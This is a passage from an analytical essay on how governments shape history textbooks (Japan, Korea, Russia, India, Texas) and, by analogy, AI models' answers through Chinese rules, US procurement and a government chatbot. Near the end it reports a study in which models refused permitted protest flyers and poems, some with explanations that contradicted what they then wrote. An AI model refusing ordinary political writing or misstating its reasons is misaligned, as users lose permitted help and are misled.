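The case for a neutral host is also mixed. UNESCO's name gave Polish scholars some political protection, but commission members later doubted that the organisation had influenced the talks much, and it did not keep Polish officials out of them. The Georg Eckert Institute organised conferences and kept the work going between them, but it is German and so was not neutral between Germans and Poles. East Asia had no similar institute at the centre of its talks. *Old and New Models of Textbook Revision* (Pingel, 2010) describes how a wider range of international agencies has joined this work since the Cold War.

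The talks had different aims, which complicates all four explanations. The Germans and Poles set out to write common recommendations, so every disagreement had to end in new wording, a note recording the disagreement, or silence. The Japanese and Chinese chose from the start to write parallel papers, so the lack of a common text is little evidence of whether they could have written one. With so few commissions, each in a different political situation, nobody can say with much confidence which condition mattered most.

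### Effects on pupils and recent work

There is very little evidence that any of these books changed what pupils believe. USAID's *Out of the Broken Mirror* evaluates the Southeast European workbooks, but it covers their development from 2002 until they first appeared in 2005, which was too early to show lasting effects in classrooms. Commissions and publishers report sales, downloads and approvals, but these cannot show a change in belief. A useful study would compare similar classes with and without a joint book and question the pupils again a year later.

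The German-Polish commission still reviews both countries' history and geography curricula, and its executive committee meets every year, according to the Georg Eckert Institute's *The Joint German-Polish Textbook Commission*. Its presidium met in Krzyżowa, in south-western Poland, in October 2025 to discuss future research, according to the Foundation for Polish-German Cooperation's *Krzyżowa, 10-12.10.2025* (2025). A seminar there also covered artificial intelligence in history teaching, according to the foundation's programme for *Overcoming Hostility. How to Teach About the Experience of World War II?* (2025).

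Scholars are preparing teaching materials for a future Polish-Ukrainian textbook modelled on the German-Polish one, according to *Ukraine–Poland–Europe* (2026), from the Centre for Historical Research in Berlin. They will have to decide how to describe the 1943 massacres of Polish civilians by Ukrainian nationalists in Volhynia, which the two countries still quarrel over even as Poland supports Ukraine against Russia. The centre's *Teaching Transnational History* describes a related project that brings together German, Polish and Ukrainian scholars.

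The Southeast European workbooks are online again in nine languages. Zvezdana Kovač, who used to direct the organisation behind them, hopes education ministries will recommend them, according to the European Fund for the Balkans' *The Joint History Books with a new digital home*.

The official talks in East Asia have not recovered in the same way. Japan and South Korea have not published a third joint study, and there is no sign that the withheld Japanese and Chinese papers will appear. In 2010 Bu Ping told China Daily that he hoped later research would lead to a history textbook endorsed by the governments of China, Japan and South Korea, but they have not produced one.

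## What happens when one government approves the textbooks

Poland's education ministry could keep the German-Polish history book out of ordinary use because it approves the textbooks that schools may use. A government with this power seldom has to write history itself, because it can return a draft with comments and leave the rewriting to the publisher. Japan's system is the best documented, because the historian Ienaga Saburo fought it in court for 32 years and the judgments record what officials asked him to change.

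### From draft to classroom in Japan

The Japanese state compiled school textbooks until the end of the Second World War. Since 1948, private publishers have written them, and the education ministry has approved or rejected them.

Officials judge each draft by published criteria. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning whether or not a Minister of Education's opinions for improvement* (1997) describes the criteria in force in the early 1980s. A history book had to meet three basic requirements, including fair treatment of politics and religion, and 41 more detailed items. Some items, such as freedom from errors, were easy to check, but others left a lot to judgement, such as the rule against presenting "one-sided views alone without due consideration".

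Ministry examiners explain to the publisher what they consider defects in a draft. A council of academics and educators reports to the minister, who decides whether to approve the book. In Ienaga's time, an author had to comply with an "opinion for amendment" to gain approval but could refuse an "opinion for improvement." Local education boards or individual schools choose among the approved books.

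Examiners rarely reject a book outright. All 253 books for the first years of high school passed in March 2025, but only after examiners made 6,470 comments, according to Jiji Press's *ほぼすべてにQRコード 生成AI、情報モラル記述* (2025). One book said wartime workers were "taken" from Korea to Japan. An examiner commented that this did not follow the government's view, and the publisher changed the word to "mobilised".

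In March 2026, Japan's education ministry (MEXT) approved 220 of 224 textbooks, and the four it rejected were all history books (MEXT, 2026). A rejection need not be political, since the ministry says it rejected one of the four because it was almost identical to a book already approved for junior high schools.

Publishers also make changes that no examiner has requested. In 1988 Sanseido replaced a lesson called "War" in an English textbook after pressure from politicians of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, according to Kawamata's article on the approval system. The publisher Jikkyo used to describe in some detail the "comfort women", whom Japan's military forced to provide sex to soldiers, but it said much less in a later book. Asia Economy's *Japanese History Textbooks Greatly Reduce Description of Comfort Women* links the change to attacks from the right. That is plausible but hard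 to prove, because self-censorship leaves no written comment for a historian or judge to examine.

The Supreme Court held that textbook approval is not censorship because a publisher may still sell a rejected textbook as an ordinary book. Urata and Kotake reply in *Developments in 1993* that such a book has almost no market. The court's argument also leaves out the effect on pupils, whose textbooks can be stripped of material that adults are free to read. Ienaga covered a Japanese germ-warfare unit in a history of the Pacific War that he published for general readers in 1968, yet in 1983 the ministry made him delete the same subject from his textbook.

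### Ienaga's three lawsuits

Ienaga's high school textbook had been in print since 1952. The ministry rejected a revised version in 1963 and conditionally accepted a rewritten one in 1964. *Ienaga Textbook Screening Lawsuits, 1965-1997* traces the cases that followed.

| Suit | What Ienaga challenged | Lower courts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | The rejection of 1963 and the conditions of 1964 | Partial damages in 1974, none in 1986 | The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1993 |
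| 1967 | The rejection of six revisions | Rulings for Ienaga in 1970 and 1975 | The High Court dismissed the case in 1989 without deciding who was right |
| 1984 | Changes the ministry had demanded since 1980 | Partial damages in 1989 and 1993 | The Supreme Court upheld the system in 1997 but increased his damages |

Ienaga's second suit failed because it took too long. According to the 1970 judgment published by the Courts of Japan, one of the rejected revisions was a footnote saying that the stories of the gods and the first emperors in Japan's oldest chronicles were composed to justify the imperial family's rule. Two courts ruled for Ienaga, but the ministry had meanwhile replaced the curriculum that the book was written for, so the 1989 judgment held that he had nothing left to gain from winning.

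The third suit shows most clearly how examiners worked. Ienaga's 1980 draft said that Japanese troops killed a great number of Chinese soldiers and citizens immediately after occupying Nanjing. An examiner objected that readers might think the army had ordered the killing. He suggested writing that the victims "were involved in the turmoil and killed", which leaves out who killed them. Ienaga refused, but eventually wrote that the troops had acted "in a state of excitement". The High Court found in 1993 that the ministry had broken the law by making him add that phrase.

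Lower courts had found against the ministry on three passages, and the Supreme Court added a fourth, according to the American Historical Association. The fourth concerned Unit 731, the germ-warfare unit that killed prisoners in experiments near Harbin in China. The ministry had ordered Ienaga to delete the whole passage because, it said, no reliable research on the unit had yet appeared. The judges found, by three votes to two, that no scholar was known to deny the outline of the story. The state had to pay Ienaga 400,000 yen, then about $3,500.

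The court considers what scholars accept, not whether a passage is true. The minister can call a passage wrong if scholars widely accept the view he prefers, or one-sided if there is no established view. His demand is unlawful only if he seriously misjudges the state of scholarship. Urata and Kotake, writing about the 1993 ruling, question whether judges should decide which theories are established. But judges assess expert opinion in many other fields, and it was easier to find out whether any scholar denied the crimes of Unit 731 than to establish in court what the unit had done.

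The test does little to protect a true statement that an official considers overemphasised. Ienaga wanted to add that Japanese troops sexually assaulted women while fighting guerrillas in northern China. The examiner accepted that this had happened but said that soldiers in many wars had done the same. The Supreme Court let the ministry's demand stand because no research had shown that such assaults were unusually frequent or cruel in that region.

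The court also held that an "opinion for improvement" is normally lawful even if it is wrong, because the author can refuse it. The court unanimously upheld the ministry's right to approve textbooks. In 2005 it rejected a similar claim by another author, Takashima Nobuyoshi, according to History News Network's *Nobuyoshi Takashima*.

### Two additions to the criteria

In the summer of 1982, Japanese newspapers reported that examiners had made textbook publishers describe Japan's "aggression" in China as an "advance". The reports were wrong about that year's passages on China, but examiners had asked for softer wording before. China and South Korea protested, and in November the government added a clause to its textbook criteria that requires books to show consideration for international understanding when they cover modern history involving Japan's Asian neighbours. The Spokesman-Review notes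 that examiners then allowed references to "aggression".

The clause doesn't set a standard of evidence, since a considerate sentence can still be false. In practice it let textbook authors write what research already supported. It has also been easy to ignore. *The Abe Government and the 2014 Screening of Japanese Junior High School* (Tawara, 2015) reports that in 2015 the ministry, without comment, let the publisher Jiyusha remove the Nanjing massacre from its history book.

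The second addition, in January 2014, strengthened the ministry more than the first. Textbooks must reflect the government's unified view on an issue in modern history, or a Supreme Court ruling, where one exists (The Japan Times, 2015). Authors who give a figure on which there is no accepted view must also say that there is none.

Tawara, who campaigned against the rule, describes its first effects. Every new junior high school history book that covered the Liancourt Rocks said that South Korea occupied them unlawfully, and none mentioned South Korea's claim. A textbook from Manabisha, a publisher founded by teachers, at first failed government screening, partly because of its passages on the comfort women. It passed after Manabisha removed the term "comfort women" everywhere except in a reprinted government statement.

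The rule on figures worked better than Tawara suggests. One book had said that police, soldiers and vigilantes killed "several thousand" Koreans after the Tokyo earthquake of 1923. The revised text gave the justice ministry's count of more than 230 killed by vigilantes, explained what that count omitted, and said that estimates including the other deaths reached several thousand but were not generally accepted. Tawara finds this convoluted, but it shows pupils where the uncertainty comes from.

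### Changing books that had already passed

In April 2021 an opposition politician sent Japan's cabinet written questions about wartime history. The cabinet replied that "comfort women" was an appropriate term and that "military comfort women" could mislead. It preferred "conscription" to "forcible taking" for Korean workers. Under the 2014 rule, these answers became a standard for textbooks.

Suzuki Toshio, an official of the campaign group that helped set up Manabisha, reconstructed the next steps from parliamentary records and the revised pages. In May the ministry told parliament that publishers had to correct even books already in use, because the old wording might hinder pupils' learning. It then called 15 publishers to an online briefing and gave them a timetable for applying for corrections by the end of June. When someone asked whether the minister would formally recommend changes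 if publishers did not apply, officials said it was possible. In September the ministry approved changes at 53 places in 29 books from five publishers, and it approved more in October.

A caption in one Jikkyo textbook had said that Japan forcibly took about 800,000 Koreans to work in factories and mines. The new version says that Japan "mobilised" them. It still says that Chinese workers were forcibly taken, because the cabinet's answer concerned only Koreans.

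Some publishers worked around the new standard. A ministry official had confirmed to parliament that the rule wasn't meant to exclude other views, so Daiichi Gakushusha kept "forcible taking" in one book. It added a note that the cabinet considers the term inappropriate but that some research finds many cases amounted to forcible taking. Pupils learn more from this attribution than from either term alone, including that their government has a preferred word.

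Hagiuda Koichi, the education minister, defended the changes by comparing them to a correction about the hammer thrower Murofushi Koji, whose Olympic silver became gold after the winner lost his title in a doping case. The comparison fails because who won the gold was settled, whereas the cabinet was choosing a term for events on which historians had long published evidence. Japan's Supreme Court had used the term "forcibly taken" in 2007 for Koreans brought to Hiroshima. The 2014 rule names both court rulings and cabinet decisions but does not specify which prevails when they conflict.

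Such changes may soon reach pupils faster. Japan will allow textbooks with digital parts from 2030, and in October 2026 the ministry's council proposed that publishers update them as soon as the minister approves a correction. The proposal would cover corrections to wording that might hinder learning, the category the ministry used in 2021 (春夏冬, 2026, *教科書の動画は1本3分まで、1点あたり20〜90分 検定調査審議会が第一次論点整理*). Publishers already correct about 40,000 places a year, many of them misprints, so a change of historical terms would be easy to overlook, but the council wants publishers to tell schools and pupils promptly about each change.

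### South Korea's state textbook

A South Korean government went further and tried to replace approved books with its own. The military ruler Park Chung-hee had imposed a single history textbook in 1973, and the state allowed private alternatives from 2003. In October 2015 his daughter, President Park Geun-hye, announced a return to one state-written book from 2017 (Park, *South Korea Nationalizes History Textbooks*). Her government argued that some existing books leaned left and were sympathetic to North Korea.

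Two years earlier, the ministry had approved a history textbook from Kyohak, a right-leaning publisher. Critics said the book distorted the history of Japanese rule and the later dictatorship. Index on Censorship's *South Koreans clash over history books* describes the dispute. Almost no school adopted the book, a choice that a single compulsory textbook would have removed.

All of South Korea's major daily newspapers opposed the government's plan to require its own history textbooks, which was unusual in such a divided press, according to Sino-NK's *History and the State* (2017). The government then made the books optional. Only three schools volunteered to use them, all private and in one conservative province, and two withdrew after parents and pupils resisted, according to Korea Exposé's *Only High School Using Park Geun-hye's History Textbook Faces Rough Year*. Only one of about 5,500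 middle and high schools remained, and a court temporarily stopped it from using the book after parents sued, according to History News Network's *South Korea's New Leader Abolishes State-Issued History Textbooks*.

CGTN (2017) gives a higher figure, about 80 willing schools, which may include schools that wanted the book only as extra reading. Either way, hardly anyone used it. By then, parliament had impeached Park over a corruption scandal. Her successor, Moon Jae-in, scrapped the state textbooks on 12 May 2017, three days after his election.

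A Korean court had earlier upheld the ministry's power to order revisions in private textbooks, according to The OWP. Moon's order left that power in place.

### Russia's five-month textbook

In Russia, the presidential aide Vladimir Medinsky co-wrote new history textbooks for the last two school years with Anatoly Torkunov, who heads the foreign ministry's university, and the historian Alexander Chubaryan. Medinsky presented the textbooks on 7 August 2023 alongside the education minister, Sergey Kravtsov. The volume for the final year completely rewrites the chapters on the 1970s to the 2000s, according to Meduza's *'Such unique times are rare in history'* (2023).

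SBS's *Russia unveils new history textbooks that praise the invasion of Ukraine* reports that Kravtsov said the book took just under five months, and that Medinsky boasted no Russian textbook had ever appeared so quickly. The first volume of the German-Polish textbook took eight years. The Russian schedule left outside historians little time to find mistakes, though speed alone doesn't prove the book wrong. DW reports that all Russian schools were to use the books from that September.

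The last pages of the 447-page textbook cover the invasion of Ukraine, which the book calls a "special military operation". It presents the West as trying to dismember Russia and seize its resources. Pupils must then answer, "What reasons forced Russia to start the Special Military Operation?", according to Albanian Daily News' *Kremlin Aide Writes History of Ukraine War for School Pupils*. The question presupposes that Russia had no choice, so even a pupil who learned every fact in the chapter would have no way to answer that Russia chose to invade.

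The book also says that NATO expanded eastwards despite promises not to. Historians disagree about what Western leaders promised Soviet leaders in 1990, but the book presents one side of that dispute as a cause of the war. The Star's *Kremlin aide rewrites Russian history for a society at war* (2023) notes that some Russian historians reject the book's account, but they had no approved book in which to say so. Medinsky did agree to change a passage on Stalin's deportation of the Chechens after Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya, objected to it.

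### Deletions in India

India's National Council of Educational Research and Training (NCERT), a body under the central government, changed its textbooks mainly by cutting material. In June 2022 it listed what it would drop, including passages on Mughal rule, the suspension of civil liberties in 1975, and the anti-Muslim riots in Gujarat in 2002, when Narendra Modi, now prime minister, led the state. The council said it was removing repeated or difficult content to lighten the load on pupils who had lost school time in the pandemic.

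When the new books appeared in 2023, The Indian Express found cuts that were not on the list. A politics textbook no longer said that Gandhi's pursuit of Hindu-Muslim unity had provoked Hindu extremists, or that the government had banned the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS) after his assassination. The RSS is a Hindu nationalist organisation, and the ruling party grew out of it. Scroll.in's *NCERT drops RSS ban, attempts to assassinate Gandhi from textbooks* lists the changes.

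The council's director, Dinesh Saklani, said that the omissions from the list might have been an oversight, according to The Wire. BOOM's *'Minor Changes'* reports that the council then gave a different explanation, saying that it did not announce minor changes, to avoid confusing teachers and pupils. The aim of reducing pupils' work could explain removing a whole chapter, but it does not explain removing the description of Gandhi's killer as a Brahmin who edited an extremist newspaper, because that cut saves almost no time.

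*Mughals and Gandhi* (Andrabi, 2023) reports that about 250 historians signed a protest. They objected to the removal of a chapter on the Mughals from the final-year history book. The Hindu reports that they also objected because the council had not consulted the historians and schoolteachers who wrote the books.

The government gave another reason in July 2024, in an answer to the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2024). It said that history, politics and sociology books described riots differently, and that some deletions were necessary to harmonise them. Pupils need consistent dates and numbers, but historians and sociologists ask different questions about a riot, and harmonising their answers removes part of what a pupil could learn from reading both.

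Later revisions also changed descriptions. Rajmohan Gandhi, a historian and the Mahatma's grandson, complained that the mosque at Ayodhya, which a Hindu crowd demolished in 1992, had become "a three-domed structure". The phrase is accurate but doesn't say that the building was a mosque. Some state governments run by other parties have resisted, and Kerala printed supplementary books to restore deleted material.

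### Texas and rule by majority

The Texas State Board of Education, whose 15 members are elected from districts, votes on the standards that schools must teach. In September 2025 it voted 8–7 for a social studies plan that gives more time to Texas and the United States and less to world history. Two Republicans joined the Democrats in opposing it, and the vote reversed the board's preliminary decision two days earlier, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

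In January 2026 the board voted 8–5 to approve a list of core topics, according to FOX 4's *Despite public pushback, Texas social studies overhaul moves to next phase* (2026). On 26 June it adopted the standards for the lower grades and a required reading list that includes passages from the Bible. Schwartz's *Why Texas' Fight Over Social Studies Standards Has National Consequences* (2026) reports that both take effect in the 2030–31 school year. The board adopted the high school standards on 4 September, according to Cave's *SBOE gives final approval to controversial social studies standards* (2026).

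Most of the people who testified before the September vote opposed the changes, and many Muslim speakers objected to the wording on Islam, according to FOX 4's *Texas education board approves controversial school curriculum changes*. Opponents are more likely to attend a hearing, so the testimony shows little about what Texans in general think. Voters elected the board members and can see how each of them voted, whereas Japanese examiners and Indian expert panels are not accountable to voters in this way.

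A narrow majority can still set the account that every pupil learns, including the children of those who voted against it. In September 2025, one changed vote would have defeated the framework, even with the same evidence about the past. Majorities also have no special skill at finding errors. In February 2026 the board voted 9–6 for about 4,200 corrections to Bluebonnet, a curriculum with biblical content that the state's education agency had produced. Edison (2026), in *Texas education board approves 4,200 corrections in Bible-infused curriculum*, describes concerns about copyright, formatting errors and typos. In California's dispute over Hinduism, by contrast, an appointed board consulted outside scholars before it decided.

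### What restrained each government

Five restraints recur in these disputes. The last column of the table considers a single language model that people use in many countries.

| Restraint | Where it worked | Where it failed | Counterpart for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Japan, where Ienaga won on four passages | South Korea, where a court upheld the power to order revisions | Partial |
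| Rival publishers | Japan, where authors kept some disputed terms | Russia, where one book serves all schools | Only if users can switch to another model |
| Refusal by schools, teachers and parents | South Korea, where almost no school took the state book | Texas, where schools must teach the standards | Weak |
| Foreign protest | Japan in 1982 | Japan in 2026 | Strong, but governments can misuse it |
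| Elections | South Korea in 2017 | India, where voters kept the government in office in 2024 | None |

A court needs a decision to review. Ienaga had dated demands from a named ministry, with reasons, and could show judges his wording before and after the revision. A government that reports an error to OpenAI or Google is making a request, which the company may refuse and the public may never learn about. Such a request resembles the "opinion for improvement" that Japan's Supreme Court declined to examine. A national court could still order a company to disclose or undo a correction, but courts in other countries might order the opposite.

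Rival publishers gave Japanese schools a real choice of textbooks. Kwon reports in *Japan's Comfort Women and Forced Labor* that in 2021 a Yamakawa book that said some comfort women were forcibly taken or deceived was set to become the most widely used in its subject. Competing chatbots can offer a similar choice to anyone who compares their answers. Comparing them helps less if the models learned from the same official text, and it isn't possible at a school that has only one chatbot.

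People can reject government-written material only if they can identify it. Korean parents knew which textbook the government had written and could object before lessons began. A school can reject a whole chatbot, but its teachers can't see which answers a ministry has influenced, or read them all in advance as an examiner reads a book. Japan's council has not decided whether textbooks may contain AI that generates new answers. According to the education ministry's record of their comments, members of the council's Japanese-language panel thought accuracy would be too hard to ensure.

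Foreign protest may have more effect on a company than on a ministry. *Government of South Korea Strongly Protests Japan's Textbooks* (Kim and Seo, 2026) reports that when Japan approved more textbooks claiming the islets in March 2026, South Korea summoned a Japanese diplomat and demanded corrections. Japan's government could ignore this because Koreans don't choose Japanese schoolbooks. OpenAI has customers in both countries, so it has more reason to listen. But South Korea would use the same pressure whether it wanted a false date fixed or Japan's claim removed, and a government with a larger market could press harder.

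South Korean voters could replace the president who wanted a state textbook. A language model's users have no equivalent of that election, because they don't form an electorate. If the board in Texas or the cabinet in Tokyo persuaded a company to adopt a correction for everyone, South Koreans would have no vote on the correction or on the body that proposed it.

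## How a state can capture a model's answers and values

State capture here means a government gaining lasting control over what a supposedly independent source presents as true or good. Political scientists more often use the term for the reverse, when companies gain control of a government, but media researchers already apply the idea of government capture to news outlets. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) draws on the State Media Monitor database, which rates outlets by funding, governance and editorial control and has separate categories for "captured" public and private media.

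A government can capture a broadcaster or a chatbot and still leave most of its output accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish capture from correction. Who has power over the answer matters more.

If a ministry tells OpenAI that a model gives a wrong date, the company can check the date and reject the report. Capture begins when the ministry can impose the change or punish a refusal, because then nobody outside the government has to agree that the old answer was wrong.

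A public record, like the written demands that Ienaga took to court in Japan, makes capture harder to sustain. People also need to be able to appeal to somebody other than the ministry, so that a historian with a new document, or a minority whose account has disappeared, can get the correction reversed.

The most serious sign of capture is that correcting a single fact also makes the model favor the government more generally. A model that has learned to call Dokdo Korean repeats one side of one dispute, but it might also become less likely to write a leaflet against South Korea's president, or start advising users to support the government. This could happen by accident, since narrow training sometimes has broad side effects. A developer can check for it by asking the model about other subjects before and after the correction.

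South Korea's scheme for reporting chatbot errors has some of these features, since the ministry behind it also oversees the institute that judges the reports. But the companies could refuse the recommendations, and the reports concerned single facts, so calling the scheme capture would be an exaggeration.

### Five types of intervention

The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* sorts what governments do about AI into five types. The examples in the last column apply these types to a model's answers. The initiative brings together technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics to work on free expression and privacy.

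| Type | What it covers | How it could change answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Hard" governance | Binding laws, regulations and court orders | A law lets a service operate only if its answers meet political conditions |
| "Soft" governance | Non-binding standards and guidelines | A standard describes which training data developers should remove |
| Investment | Public money, subsidies and partnerships | A ministry pays for a national model and scores its answers |
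| Procurement and usage | What governments buy, and on what terms | Agencies buy only models that meet the government's idea of neutrality |
| Diffuse and informal interventions | Policies with other aims, and private pressure on companies | An official telephones a company, or state media fill the web with free articles |

Any of these can also protect people. For example, a law can require a company to assess its effects on human rights. The type of intervention therefore doesn't show whether a government is capturing a model.

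The list covers only what governments do, so it omits self-censorship by companies. A company may drop a sensitive answer to avoid trouble that no official has threatened, as Japanese textbook publishers seem to have done.

### What China requires and what it offers

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services for the public in mainland China. They require providers to uphold the "core socialist values", twelve values the Communist Party promotes, from prosperity and democracy to patriotism and friendship. The party decides what these words mean in China, though few people anywhere would object to most of them. The measures also ban content that harms the nation's image, which could include an accurate account of a famine.

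A service that could influence public opinion has to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. Inspectors can ask where its training data came from and how staff labelled it. A provider that discovers illegal content has to stop it, correct the problem by measures such as further training, and report it. This comes close to compulsory corrective data, because the state decides which answers need correcting even though the company may write the examples.

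If a provider refuses to make corrections, the authorities can suspend its service. They can also take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules. Users have the right to complain to the authorities about a service that doesn't comply, but the rules provide no similar procedure for someone who thinks a true answer was removed because of them.

A committee under China's internet regulator has also released a politically approved dataset of 50 billion tokens in 100 million entries, according to The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens*. Developers can download it after registering and proving their identity. The 2023 measures promote shared platforms for training data but do not require anyone to use this dataset.

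The approved dataset is too small to train a large model from scratch. Even OpenAI's GPT-3, now a very old model, drew on about 410 billion tokens of filtered web text. A developer could still mix the approved data into a larger collection or use it in later training. Waight and colleagues' training experiment showed that a small dataset can have an effect.

A national standard contains more detailed instructions for pretraining and fine-tuning data. SAMR, China's market regulator, published the standard, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the 2024 draft in English as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025).

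Under the draft, developers were to record their sources and identify risky content. The final text adds that they should not use a source if more than 5 per cent of the data checked is "illegal and harmful". They should also combine foreign data with a reasonable proportion of domestic data, though the standard gives no figure. Data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan counts as foreign.

The data standard takes its definition of harmful content from a companion standard, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The 29 relevant risks range from breaches of privacy and copyright to inciting the overthrow of the socialist system and harming the national image. If a checker judged that 6 per cent of the articles in a Taiwanese newspaper's archive harmed China's image, the developer would have to leave out the whole archive, including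 the articles the checker considered harmless.

The final data standard tells developers to use data that fit "human values or ethics" for alignment, which means training a model to follow chosen values. It does not define these values or ethics, and it only recommends a procedure for checking that the data fit them. The companion standard describes how a company can build its own collection of such examples. Workers receive training and take a test on the relevant laws before they label the data, and at least one other person approves each item. The labelling rules should cover all the listed risks, including the political ones. The company's staff therefore write down the values under the state's definitions.

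The companion standard also suggests two sets of at least 500 test questions each. A model has to refuse the questions in one set and should answer those in the other, which cover subjects including China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". The second set protects users from a model that refuses anything sensitive. But it also means a developer can't pass the test by keeping its model silent about Chinese history. The model has to give an account of that history that doesn't harm the national image.

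| Rule or dataset | Status |
|---|---|
| Interim measures of 2023 | Binding on services for the public |
| Approved dataset of 50 billion tokens | Offered for download |
| Data standard and companion standard of 2025 | Formally recommended |
| Measures of 2026 on AI companions | Binding on those services only |

The companion standard is meant to support official filing and testing, so a company that ignored it might find it harder to get its service through that process, even though the standards are only "recommended". CSET doubts, however, that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu also had some say in the rules, since they helped to draft the companion standard along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

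One clause in SAMR's data standard directs developers to record and publish when and how they changed their fine-tuning data in successive rounds. If they did so, outside researchers could follow a correction from one version to the next. But the standard's compliance check covers only whether the records exist, not whether they were published.

China's newest binding rules cover AI companions, services that imitate a personality and offer lasting emotional contact. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that the rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and require training data to comply with the core socialist values. They also forbid "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that a draft also called for datasets to conform to traditional Chinese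 culture.

Most of these rules protect users, for instance by banning emotional manipulation and virtual partners for children. The political conditions still matter more in a companion service than in a search tool, because people may accept a remark from a trusted companion that they would question in a newspaper. Providers that refuse to comply risk a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) and an order to stop the service. The rules do not apply to educational tools or tools for answering factual questions.

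### American purchasing rules

The United States has instead used its purchasing power. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means developers do not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

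The order targets factual errors but also makes a political choice. One of its examples was a plain error, in which an image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures. But the only ideology it called a "dogma" was diversity, equity and inclusion, which Trump opposes. A supplier could reasonably conclude that officials would look harder for bias in favor of it than for bias against it.

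In December 2025 the White House's budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to get documents from suppliers explaining how their models work. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. It is unclear how strictly they enforce the new terms, or whether any company has lost a contract because of them.

These rules are much weaker than China's. Anyone can read the order, and a company can decline to sell to the government or take a contract dispute to court. The order also lets suppliers disclose their models' standing instructions to show that they comply, which gives agencies something to check.

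The order could still affect people with no connection to the government. A developer that sells one model to everyone may find it cheaper to retrain that model than to maintain a federal version, and a user in Seoul would then get answers adjusted for an agency in Washington. The developer could avoid this by giving the model separate standing instructions for federal customers.

### The America.gov chatbot

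On 29 September 2026 the US government launched a chatbot on America.gov to help people find federal information and services. When asked that day about widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election, it answered that Joe Biden had won and that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. Trump, who unveiled the chatbot, falsely claims that he won that election. Democratic politicians quickly shared the chatbot's answers.

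The next day the chatbot answered the question about fraud with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It still contradicted Trump on other subjects. Asked about his claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, it said official price data did not support the claim.

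Nobody outside the government knows why the answer changed. An official may have ordered the change, or an engineer may have added a general rule against discussing elections, which would be a normal precaution for a public service five weeks before the midterms. A systematic effort to protect Trump's claims is less likely, because the answer on inflation stayed in place. The White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated".

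Whatever the reason, the new answer wrongly treated the winner of the 2020 election as a subject of political commentary, when it is a matter of record. The government did not disclose what it had changed. Users at least know that the government runs America.gov, so they can allow for its interests.

### Refusals that cross borders

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, tested whether models reflect one country's speech laws in what they write for people elsewhere. The Board is a group of outside experts that makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds it through a trust that Meta does not control, and one of the tested models was Meta's.

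The researchers chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). In each place they picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. In March 2026 they sent ten models seven requests about each target, repeating each request five times. One request was for a critical protest flyer, one was for a satirical poem, three were for yes-or-no opinions, and two concerned violence against the authorities.

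The researchers sent every request in English from Australia, through servers mostly in the United States. Technical failures left them with 13,524 of a possible 14,000 responses. Automatic classifiers sorted these into refusals and other answers, and agreed with human reviewers 97 per cent of the time on a separate sample of 390.

The models refused 34 per cent of the requests for flyers and poems about the restrictive places, but only 14 per cent of those about the permissive ones. These figures are averages, and the rates differed widely between models.

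| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing, but both of Google's models would probably refuse if the company had made a deal with the Thai or Chinese government. Taiwan protects political speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, which is another reason to doubt a direct link between laws and refusals. Models may have learned to treat some places as sensitive, whatever their laws.

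Some refusals may also come from concern for the user. When models answered that there was no good reason to protest against a restrictive government, 57 per cent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent for permissive governments. Handing out leaflets against the king can lead to prison in Bangkok but is legal in Brisbane. A model that refuses to write such a leaflet for a user in Brisbane therefore extends the reach of Thai law, even if its developer only wanted to keep people safe.

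The models refused the other kinds of request about equally often for both groups of countries. They declined to give an opinion 41 per cent of the time for each group, which suggests that developers had set a general policy on opinions. But the answers differed. Both DeepSeek models, for example, always said users should not protest against the Chinese authorities.

The models' refusals often included reasons, but these are no evidence of the cause, because a language model has no access to a record of its training. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, with the explanation that it couldn't criticise "any other political leader" either. It then wrote all five flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, but this doesn't show that anyone in Thailand had contacted Google. The same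 caution applies to the America.gov chatbot's statement about its own rules.

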